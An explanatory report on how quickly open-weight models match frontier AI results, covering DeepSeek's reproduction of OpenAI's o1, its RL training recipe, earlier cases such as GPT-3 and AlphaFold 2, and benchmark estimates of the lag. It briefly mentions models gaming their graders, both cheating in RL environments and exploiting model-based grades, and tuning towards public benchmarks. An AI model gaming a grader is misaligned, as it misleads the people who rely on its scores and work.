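# Will future frontier AI results be reproduced as quickly as reasoning models were?

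## What counts as reproducing a frontier result

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given date. A few companies make them, and most of these companies keep their models closed, which means they sell access to models running on their own servers and keep the trained parameters (the weights) private. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these have tended to reach the level of closed frontier models after a delay. The delay was short for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI showed its first, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released the comparable R1, an open-weight model, about four months later. Whether later frontier results will be reproduced as quickly depends partly on what counts as reproduction, since the delay can be a few months by one standard and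 more than a year by another.

### How developers make a model

Training a language model means setting its weights, which are billions of numbers. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model predicts an enormous body of text piece by piece, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not reliably do what a user asks.

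Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers usually train it first on worked examples of good answers, then with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model tries a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming, so RL on these tasks can run at large scale without human graders.

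*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete timetable for one such model, Olmo 3 Think. The model comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, and has 32 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models. Pretraining and two short follow-up stages took about 47 days, and post-training about nine, on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. Those 56 days cover only running a recipe that Ai2 had already settled on. They exclude the research that found the recipe, which a follower (a developer trying to match a result that someone else has already shown) hopes to skip.

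An RL environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises by RL. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give examples. In one, the model edits the files in a code repository to fix a bug, and a grader runs the tests. In another, it uses a copy of the Airbnb website to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. Good environments take work to build. If the model's attempts at a task all pass or all fail, the algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce, and the model learns nothing. A poorly designed grader will also reward cheating, such as looking up the fix in a later version of the code.

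Reasoning models came out of this kind of training. OpenAI trained o1 by RL on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and Barber and Denain date the wave of RL for capabilities from o1. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace, before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between models with and without reasoning using a riddle about something that lives high up, then goes through a grinder, then drowns. A model without reasoning answered that it was a sugar cube and explained why that fitted the clues. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean.

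Traces matter to followers because they contain the working as well as the answer. A follower that can see them can train its own model on them, a form of distillation (training one model on a stronger model's outputs). Developers may therefore show, summarise or hide their traces. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, list hidden "thinking" processes among the parts of a closed product that outsiders cannot separate from the language model inside it.

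### Four standards of reproduction

The least demanding standard is that another company matches the score, even if it keeps its model as private as the original. This shows that a second organisation has the people, chips and know-how, and it gives customers another supplier, but people outside the two companies still don't have a model of their own.

Some researchers require much more than a matching score. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier, covers models resembling OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 and defines replication as training a model of identical architecture from scratch and scoring within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks (standard tests). Hardly any developers attempt this. Cottier knew of two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3, one of them successful, and found nine other models of the same class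 that did not appear to be replication attempts. A looser definition that counts any route to the same result fits the industry better.

A second standard requires an open-weight model that matches the result. Michaelov and colleagues define an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run it on any input. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model, modify it and keep a copy, whatever its developer later decides.

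Weights alone, though, do not show anyone how to make another such model, as a published recipe does. DeepSeek released the weights of R1, its reproduction of o1, but *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) records that the company did not fully release the implementation details. Many groups then tried to repeat the training with open data. One of these efforts, Hugging Face's *Open R1*, had the stated aim of building the "missing pieces" of DeepSeek's pipeline so that everybody could reproduce it.

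The most demanding standard is a fully open release, which includes the weights, training data and training code, so that anyone with enough computing power can rebuild the model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for such releases and treats openness as a spectrum. NVIDIA's Nemotron models are partly open, with much of their data public but not all. Few prominent models are fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for.

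Olmo 3 meets the fully open standard. When Ai2 released it in November 2025, it was the first fully open reasoning model with 32 billion weights or more, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. Its results give a rough idea of how far fully open models trail open-weight models of the same size. An updated version released in December scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Alibaba in April, scored 80.8%, so the fully open model took about eight months to nearly match it on that test. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Olmo 3 was still behind, with 57.5% to Qwen's 67.3%. Ai2 had trained on about a sixth as much text, which may account for some of the difference.

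The dates can be far apart. For example, suppose that on 1 March a company releases a closed model that scores 80% on a hard mathematics test, a level no released model has reached before.

| Standard | What happens | Date | Months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company matches the score | A rival's closed model scores 80% | 1 May | 2 |
| An open-weight model matches it | A start-up posts the weights of a model that scores 80% | 1 July | 4 |
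| A published recipe lets others repeat it | A university group describes a method so fully that other laboratories also reach 80% | 1 October | 7 |
| A fully open release lets anyone rebuild it | A non-profit publishes weights, data and code for a model that scores 80% | 1 May, a year later | 14 |

In December, a customer choosing between suppliers would no longer consider the result new, but a researcher who wanted to trace the model's skill back to its training data would still have nothing to work with.

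The events need not come in this order. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training process and settings when it announced the model in May 2020, so much of the recipe was public from the start. The explicit replication that succeeded, Meta's OPT-175B, still took until May 2022, mainly because computing power and experienced staff were scarce. Even then, researchers needed Meta's approval to download the weights, so someone who insists on weights that anybody can download would have to choose a still later date. With R1, the weights were released before outsiders had a complete recipe.

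### When the clock starts

The lag also depends on whether it is counted from the first internal success, the announcement or the release. The company in the invented case might have first seen the 80% score internally on 1 December, announced it on 1 February and released the model on 1 March. Counting from the internal success instead of the release adds three months to every figure in the table, so the open-weight lag becomes seven months instead of four. Across all the standards and starting dates, the lag for the same events ranges from two months to seventeen.

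There is a case for each date. Internal success is when the capability first exists and its developer can begin to use it. Followers learn from the announcement that the capability is possible, which can be most of what they lack. Rethink Priorities concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips for a model like GPT-3 and mainly lacked the insight that it would be so useful. Public release gives followers a working model to test against and, if its terms or defences allow, to distil from.

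How long it took to surpass GPT-3 depends on which date is used for Gopher, the first model to do better. DeepMind dated Gopher to December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but did not publish the paper on it until December 2021, nineteen months after GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months after it could have been ready, and DeepMind the Gopher paper for about nine, in both cases partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

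Outsiders can rarely establish when a developer achieved a result internally. Bengio and colleagues point out that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build the most advanced models, and least about those that companies use only in-house. Sometimes a result becomes public before the model is released. In 2025, for example, an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level.

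Studies of the lag therefore mostly count from public release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day an open-weight model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well. These dates are easy to check, but, as Raschka acknowledges, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the company in the invented case had kept its model in-house until August, the count would have started from the rival's release on 1 May. The measured lag would have been two months instead of four, even though no follower had worked faster (assuming that neither the rival nor the start-up needed to learn from the released model). A falling lag can therefore mean that followers have sped up or that leaders are keeping their models private for longer.

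The choice of end date can also cause confusion. Raschka gives two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December 2026. It was 64 days behind on 4 November, when its weights came out, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The first figure measures how long the reproduction took, while the second measures how old the best open-weight performance had become. The second grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

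### The question, and the forces on each side

The question is how many months pass before an open-weight model matches a new frontier result, and whether that number is rising or falling. The count starts when the first closed model to reach a given level is publicly released, and ends when anyone can download the weights of an open model that matches it. Open weights are the most useful standard because once they are released, the original developer and any government that regulates it can no longer decide who uses the capability. Open-weight releases also have public dates, and few models ever meet the fully open standard.

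Recent estimates differ on whether open-weight models' lag behind the frontier is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found the lag in hacking skills narrowing to between four and seven months. The measured lag also depends on what counts as a match, since a model can match the frontier on well-known public tests and remain behind on private ones.

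Four forces should make reproduction slower:

- Training is expensive: Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.
- Developers keep their RL environments and training data private, and Barber and Denain report that some pay four to five times the usual price for exclusive use of an environment.
- A developer that hides its model's reasoning traces leaves followers with only the final answers, or a summary of the working, to train on.
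- Companies publish less about their methods than they used to, which Michaelov and colleagues put down to the wish to preserve a competitive advantage.

Three others should make it faster:

- Computing power gets cheaper, so that OPT-175B's final training run cost about $1.7 million by Rethink Priorities' estimate, against $12 million for GPT-3's two years before.
- Distillation lets a follower acquire abilities cheaply from a stronger model, and Bengio and colleagues note that it can work even when that model is closed.
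- Chinese laboratories keep releasing strong models with open weights, and they made nine of the ten that Lambert lists as key open-weight releases since the start of 2025.

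## Case histories of past reproductions

### From o1-preview to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) later. Several other releases around that time make the lag harder to summarize as a single four-month figure.

| Date | Release | Access | Days after o1-preview |
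|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | Closed | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | Chat website only | 69 |
| 27 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ preview | Open weights | 76 |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI's full o1 | Closed | 84 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 | Open weights | 130 |
| 5 March 2025 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B | Open weights | 174 |

According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 would place among the top 500 students in the United States on AIME. OpenAI credited a large-scale RL algorithm that taught the model to use its chain of thought well. Other researchers therefore knew what kind of training to try, but OpenAI kept the algorithm, the training problems and the full chains of thought private.

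DeepSeek (2024) put a preview of its reasoning model online ten weeks after o1-preview came out and promised to release open models. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that DeepSeek's preview scored 52.5% on AIME, against 44.6% for o1-preview, but scored lower on graduate-level science, practical coding and logic puzzles. A week later, Alibaba released the weights of a reasoning model as a 20-gigabyte download. In *QwQ*, Willison (2024) described Alibaba's model as clearly inspired by o1.

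Closed rivals may have been faster still. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so even if the rumour is true, Anthropic was probably more than two weeks behind.

ChatGPT subscribers got the full o1 on 5 December, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model with 34% reduced error rate* (2024). Developers got it in mid-December, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes the full version of its o1 reasoning model available* (2024) reports that OpenAI at first limited access to those spending at least $1,000 a month.

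DeepSeek compared R1 with this December model, using OpenAI's published scores because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. R1 scored higher on AIME (79.8% to o1's 79.2%) and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (65.9% to 63.4%). It scored lower on GPQA (71.5% to 75.7%) and much lower on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall (30.1% to 47.0%).

The lag depends on how o1's performance is measured. R1 reached the full o1's scores in mathematics and competitive programming 46 days after subscribers could use o1, but open-weight models took about 8.5 months to match o1 on a composite of many benchmarks. The 46 days also don't measure how long the work took, since DeepSeek had put a preview of its own model online two weeks before the full o1 appeared.

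### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek describes the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The version published with the model outlined the method, and a longer version added many of the figures below.

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of text dating up to July 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview two months after that cutoff, so DeepSeek was probably already working on the base model by then.

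Next, DeepSeek gathered problems whose answers a program could check: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 in logic. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

DeepSeek then applied RL to the base model directly, without first showing it any worked examples. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write 16 answers to each question. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for following the required format. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

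$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$, the advantage, sets how strongly the algorithm reinforces that answer. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and ignore the format reward. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58, which makes it less likely. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO doesn't need this model, which saves memory and computing power.

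DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each, and the model's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches without having been given examples of doing so. It reasoned well but was awkward to use, since it mixed Chinese and English in a single trace and had little training in anything besides reasoning.

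DeepSeek made R1 by cleaning up the result in four stages:

1. It collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct traces, had DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators rewrite them in a readable style, and trained the base model on them.
2. It ran RL on reasoning problems again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It sampled many answers from the resulting model and kept the correct ones. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which it added 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks, and it trained the base model on the whole set.
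4. It finished with a second round of RL, which mixed checkable problems with general requests that other models graded for helpfulness and safety.

Finally, DeepSeek trained six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama series on the same 800,000 examples. DeepSeek (2025) released these distilled models alongside R1, under a licence that lets anyone train other models on R1's outputs.

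The RL for R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips, and training R1 took about 80 hours more. The total is under twelve days, excluding pretraining, DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model, and the time its staff spent preparing data.

### What made it quick

Already having a base model probably saved DeepSeek the most time. Epoch AI points out that even a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model, which might take three months. DeepSeek needed less than two weeks of new training because OpenAI's advance was in post-training and worked on a base model DeepSeek already had. If the next advance comes from a much larger pretraining run, a follower with less computing power won't have this shortcut.

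The tasks also suited RL unusually well, because competition problems are quick to check and many are free to collect. DeepSeek had difficulty with other kinds of tasks. It used model-based grades for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 rounds, because it found that training against them for longer could lead the model to exploit the grader. It did little RL on software engineering, where each attempt takes a long time to evaluate, and R1 scored only 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, compared with V3's 42.0%. Followers trying to match a model that works for hours on office or engineering tasks should expect more of these difficulties.

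Training models to reason was also new, so a modest amount of it brought a large gain. Epoch AI judges that reasoning improved efficiency far more than most innovations do. Developers have since had two years to scale up RL, and a newcomer who repeated R1's training today would only reproduce a 2024 result.

Future reproductions will probably also have a proof of concept to work from, as reproductions of o1 did. Before R1, outsiders studying reasoning models had to rely on what Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) called "potentially misleading blog posts". The method turned out to be a language model trained with a great deal of RL, much as OpenAI had indicated, though some had suspected that o1 ran an elaborate search through possible solutions each time it answered. Interconnects concluded that new technical recipes rarely protect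 a leader for long, because a proof of concept or a leak usually spreads the knowledge. A company that sells a model can hardly avoid providing the proof of concept, though it can delay doing so by keeping the model in-house.

### Matching R1 and rebuilding it

R1 then became a target for reproduction itself. Alibaba released QwQ-32B 44 days after R1, and Willison (2025), in *QwQ-32B*, quotes the company's claim that the model performed comparably to R1 with about a twentieth as many weights. Alibaba already had experience, a good base model and a reasoning preview from the previous November, so it did not need to find out exactly what DeepSeek had done.

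Groups that wanted to rebuild R1 openly had a harder time, even though they had its weights and an outline of the method. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, set out three steps for its Open-R1 project:

1. Reproduce DeepSeek's distilled models, by training small models on traces from R1.
2. Reproduce the RL that created R1-Zero, which would probably mean assembling large new sets of problems.
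3. Go all the way from a base model to a finished reasoning model through several stages of training.

The project's page marks the first step complete on 26 May 2025, about four months after R1's release. Hugging Face published 350,000 checked traces and a recipe that brought a model with 7 billion weights to the level of DeepSeek's distilled model of that size on three of four tests. The page does not mark the other two steps complete, and the May announcement is the latest item in its news list. Open-R1 therefore appears to have spent as long on the easiest third of its plan as DeepSeek spent getting from o1-preview to R1. (Hugging Face had far less reason to hurry, since anyone could already download R1.)

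Most other replications also took the easy route of training on R1's output. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists eight open datasets of worked reasoning, ranging from 817 examples to 1.4 million, and R1 generated nearly all of the reasoning in them. Light-R1's developers kept about 76,000 mathematics problems that a small model often failed, collected R1's correct solutions and trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on them. They then trained it further on about 3,000 of the hardest. The resulting model scored 73.0% on AIME, level with DeepSeek's distilled model of that size. This reproduces the distilled models, but the method needs R1's solutions, so it could not have produced R1 itself.

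*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes an attempt at the harder part, reproducing the RL training. DeepSeek had reported that RL alone took a 32-billion-weight Qwen base model to 47% on AIME. The same base model reached only 30% when the DAPO team trained it with GRPO. The team suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of its paper, and noted that other groups had had similar problems.

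It closed the gap by adding several changes to the algorithm one at a time. Better handling of answers that ran over the length limit added nine points in two steps. Loosening the cap on how much more likely a word can become in a single update added two points. With the usual cap of 20%, a word with a 1% chance can rise only to 1.2%, so unusual ideas rarely become established. The biggest single gain, from 42% to 50%, came from skipping questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because the model learns nothing from them.

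DAPO appeared on 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1, with its code and 17,000 training problems. The work was quick, but it covered only one mathematics test and a model a twentieth of R1's size. DeepSeek's longer paper later disclosed the cap on policy updates used to train R1, which was far looser than DAPO's, and described the setting as crucial.

Checking whether a reproduction matches the original result is less exact than the published scores suggest. When Hugging Face re-ran DeepSeek's distilled models on AIME 2024, the largest scored 63.0%, compared with the 70.0% DeepSeek had reported. The test has only 30 problems, so scores vary a good deal from run to run, and a lead of one or two points is little evidence that one model is better.

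### Slower and faster cases

Followers needed 24 months to reproduce GPT-3, much longer than they needed for o1. Much of GPT-3's recipe was public, but chips and experienced staff were scarce. In late 2024, DeepSeek had the chips, staff and base model to reproduce o1, but no published method to follow. Demand may also explain part of the difference, since by 2024 the industry was watching OpenAI's releases.

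OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and published almost nothing about how it had built the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released about 16 months later in July 2024, is usually considered the first open-weight model to match it. The date is debatable because smaller open models had already caught up with early versions of GPT-4 on some tests. To match GPT-4, Meta had to do its own pretraining run on a similar scale, which first required assembling a very large number of chips.

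AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is an earlier case from outside language models. DeepMind showed its results at a prediction contest in late 2020, and a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. According to Epoch AI, the team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not its specific architecture or training methods, which DeepMind revealed only on the day both groups published their papers.

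RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, averaging about 80% on the contest's proteins, compared with about 90%, on a measure of how closely the predicted shape fits the real one. Training it took 64 chips four weeks, or roughly half the computing power used for AlphaFold 2 by Epoch AI's estimate. An academic group could afford that, but could not have afforded to train GPT-3.

The closest parallel to R1 is the reproduction of gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. A little over four months later, on 27 November, DeepSeek released an open-weight model that reached the same standard on the same problems (Willison, 2025, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*). Olympiad solutions are proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of R1's training. To make up for the lack of automatic checking, DeepSeek trained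 a model to grade proofs, and it built on a base model from its existing V3 series. This suggests that, at least in mathematics, a lack of automatic checking slows followers less than R1's limits implied.

The match is not exact, because DeepSeek let its model use a great deal of computing power on each problem, and by November the questions and solutions had been public for months. The time to reproduction also has to be measured from the announcements, because OpenAI had not released its model.

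AI systems have since moved from contest problems to research, and in autumn 2026 they solved several famous open problems in mathematics. No open-weight model appears to have repeated any of these results by early December, but less time has passed than DeepSeek needed to follow o1-preview, so it is too early to conclude much. A repeat would also be hard to recognise, because a new model may well have been trained on the published proofs. A fairer test would be whether an open-weight model can solve a different open problem of similar difficulty.

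| Frontier result | Reproduction | Delay | Was the method public at first? | Did it need a new large pretraining run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 (weights on request) | 24 months | Mostly | Yes |
| AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 (less accurate) | About 7 months | In outline | No |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months | No | Yes |
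| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months | In outline | No |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 | About 4 months | No | No |

In these five cases, reproduction took longer when the training that the follower still had to do cost more. The two results that required a large new pretraining run took 16 and 24 months to reproduce, while the other three took between four and seven. Delays did not rise with secrecy in the same way, since the result with the most openly described method took the longest.

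Another possible explanation is that followers got better over time. Among the four language-model cases, each reproduction was at least as fast as the one before. AlphaFold 2 counts against this explanation because it was an early result that academics nearly matched in seven months, but it is a single case from another field and the match was incomplete. Five cases are too few to separate the two explanations. If cost is the deciding factor, a frontier result that depends on much more computing power could still take a year or more to reproduce, though it might take less time if followers have improved in general.

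The way these cases were selected also makes reproduction look faster than it is. The table includes a frontier result only if someone has since produced something close enough to count as a match, so it omits results that remain unmatched, however old they are. R1 and the olympiad model are famous partly because they came so soon. They show that a well-prepared follower can close a gap in about four months, but not how often that happens.

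## Benchmark measurements of how far open models trail

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models typically lag behind closed ones by comparing the leading models of each kind on the same benchmarks over months or years. Their estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months, and the groups disagree about whether the lag is growing.

### Computing a lag

The usual method is to pick a score on a benchmark and time how long open-weight models take to reach it after closed ones. Epoch AI publishes data that make a convenient example. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results on many benchmarks into one number. Take a score of 150 as the threshold:

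1. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150.0, on 7 August 2025. This starts the clock.
2. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026. It just misses the threshold, with 149.9.
3. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6, which stops the clock.

The lag at this threshold is 256 days, or 8.4 months. If the threshold is instead 151.6, Kimi K2.6's own score, the lag is only 5.0 months, because GPT-5 falls short of that score and the first closed model to pass it was Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025.

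The 8.4-month and five-month figures are both correct. An open-weight model reached GPT-5's level after 8.4 months, and that same model also matched a higher level that closed models had first reached only five months earlier. Some studies average the lag over many thresholds, while others measure it only at the open-weight model's own score. The second method always gives the shortest lag of all the thresholds the model has just crossed, because closed models reached the higher scores later.

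Different ways of measuring the lag can give very different results. Llama 3.1 405B took 16 months to match GPT-4, but Raschka, who uses each model's own score, puts it 71 days behind. That lag appears to be measured from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024, 71 days before Llama 3.1 405B came out.

A study of trends also has to assign each lag a date. A backward-looking study uses the date of the open-weight model's release, so the 8.4 months above would count as a measurement for April 2026. This method shows the age of the closed models that open-weight models are now matching. A forward-looking study uses the date of the closed model's release, so it would assign the same 8.4 months to August 2025, showing how long GPT-5's lead lasted.

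The forward-looking question is usually the more interesting one, since people want to know when today's best closed model will have an open-weight equal. The trouble is that the clock is still running for recent models. Suppose closed models set ten new records in June, and by December open-weight models have matched four of them, after three months on average. Averaging the four gives a lag of three months. But the other six have already lasted six months, so the true average must be at least

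$$\frac{4 \times 3 + 6 \times 6}{10} = 4.8 \text{ months.}$$

The error is worst for the newest records, because only the quickest matches have had time to happen, so a forward-looking chart that leaves out open gaps will tend to show followers speeding up even when they aren't. Backward-looking lags don't have this problem, which makes them easier to compare over time. But a record enters the data only after somebody matches it, so if open-weight developers stopped catching up altogether, a chart of completed lags would get no new points.

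### Indexes of general capability

Epoch AI has estimated the lag twice with its index, the ECI. Its October 2025 estimate, which Epoch rounds to three months in its headline, was 3.5 months (the 90% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 5.3). This is the average lag since January 2023 across all the ECI levels that both closed and open-weight models had reached. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and stayed level until OpenAI's first reasoning models arrived in September 2024.

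For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and measured how long before that day the closed frontier had last been at the same level. The lag averaged four months. The gap averaged eight ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch's definition of catching up is generous. Because benchmark scores are noisy, Epoch resamples its results many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

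The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag grew. Four months is well inside the first estimate's confidence interval, and the change in method could have raised the estimate by itself. The October method left out levels that no open-weight model had reached yet, while a daily average includes the time spent waiting for the next open-weight release. If a new open-weight model came out every two months and was always two months behind on its release day, the daily lag would climb from two months to four and then drop back, averaging three.

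Two analyses of the combined scores published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, show shorter lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) looks at the 23 of 324 open-weight models that scored higher than every earlier one. The lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus. It was down to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and 3.4 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June. The early figures are less reliable because Artificial Analysis applies 2026's tests to every model, and models from 2023 score so low that their order is partly chance.

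Raschka's lags come from a different Artificial Analysis index, designed to compare models over time. They include 130 days for R1, 95 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in summer 2026, and the 64 days for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. By this measure R1 was not unusually fast, since both Kimi models had shorter lags.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier, so American open-weight models were about three months behind Chinese ones. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* had extrapolated the narrowing gap to predict that an open model would match the frontier that day. None did, which is a reason to be cautious about extending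 these trends.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a more practical measure. It estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data in 2026 and found open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks $2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$ times as long. In Mozilla's fit, the task length for open-weight models doubles faster, every 3.9 months, which would mean the lag is shrinking.

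### Catch-up times by era

The boldest claim that the lag is shrinking comes from *Are Open Models Catching Up?* by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis. They argue that no fixed set of benchmarks can cover several years, because developers improve on each test until it no longer separates good models from better ones. They therefore divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own models and tests. They scale the scores on each test so that the era's best model gets 100, and then average the tests.

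| Era | First closed model | Tests | First open-weight model to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | School mathematics, short programs, trivia, multiple choice | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Over a year |
| Reasoning | o1 | Harder tests, such as competition mathematics and expert-level questions | Updated R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Software engineering, web research, customer service | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

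Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era. They describe a cycle in which one company finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. In their data, the original R1 scored 12.1 points below o1, so it does not count as a match. DeepSeek closed that gap only with its May update.

The cycle is plausible, but three catch-up times are little evidence that the time regularly halves, and the last one depends on which model started the agentic era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, because experts consider it the first reliable agent (a model that carries out long tasks with tools). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, scored higher on their tests, and it took six months for an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to pass GPT-5.2. If the era started with GPT-5.2, the catch-up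 time would still have fallen from 8.5 months, but by less than a third.

The comparison also covers only the first closed model of each era, and later models may be harder or easier to match. DeepSeek V3, for example, came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

### Public and private tests

Anyone, including developers about to train a model, can download the questions of a public benchmark, but the owner of a private benchmark withholds them. In the first half of 2026, a comparison of nine public and eight private benchmarks found open-weight models four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

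The comparison uses the threshold method, mostly with thresholds five percentage points apart. Each data point is the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it, and there are about 110 data points. If the same two models account for several thresholds on one benchmark, they count only once. The lag was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has since grown on both public and private benchmarks. Because the two sets share no tests, their agreement makes it less likely that the growth is an accident of which tests the researchers picked.

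Training towards the benchmarks could explain why the lag is longer on private tests. A developer can let test questions slip into its training data. More subtly, Cloutier and colleagues point out, it can build RL environments that closely resemble a public benchmark's tasks. The model then improves more on the benchmark than on the work the benchmark is supposed to represent. In *Import AI 465*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, suspects this of Kimi K3, whose scores approached those of the best closed models but which seemed brittle. Staff at SemiAnalysis, which has no such stake in Anthropic's sales, had a similar experience. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the firm's own composite, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software around it.

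Other explanations would make the private lag partly an error of measurement:

- Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the developer's own service and run Chinese models through other hosting companies. These sometimes serve a model with subtle faults, which lowers its score.
- Private benchmarks tend to test more closed models than open-weight ones. With more attempts, a closed model is more likely to cross a threshold early by luck.
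- Some private benchmarks are not private for everyone. OpenAI has had access to questions from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and the ARC tests of abstract reasoning send their questions to closed models through the developers' services.

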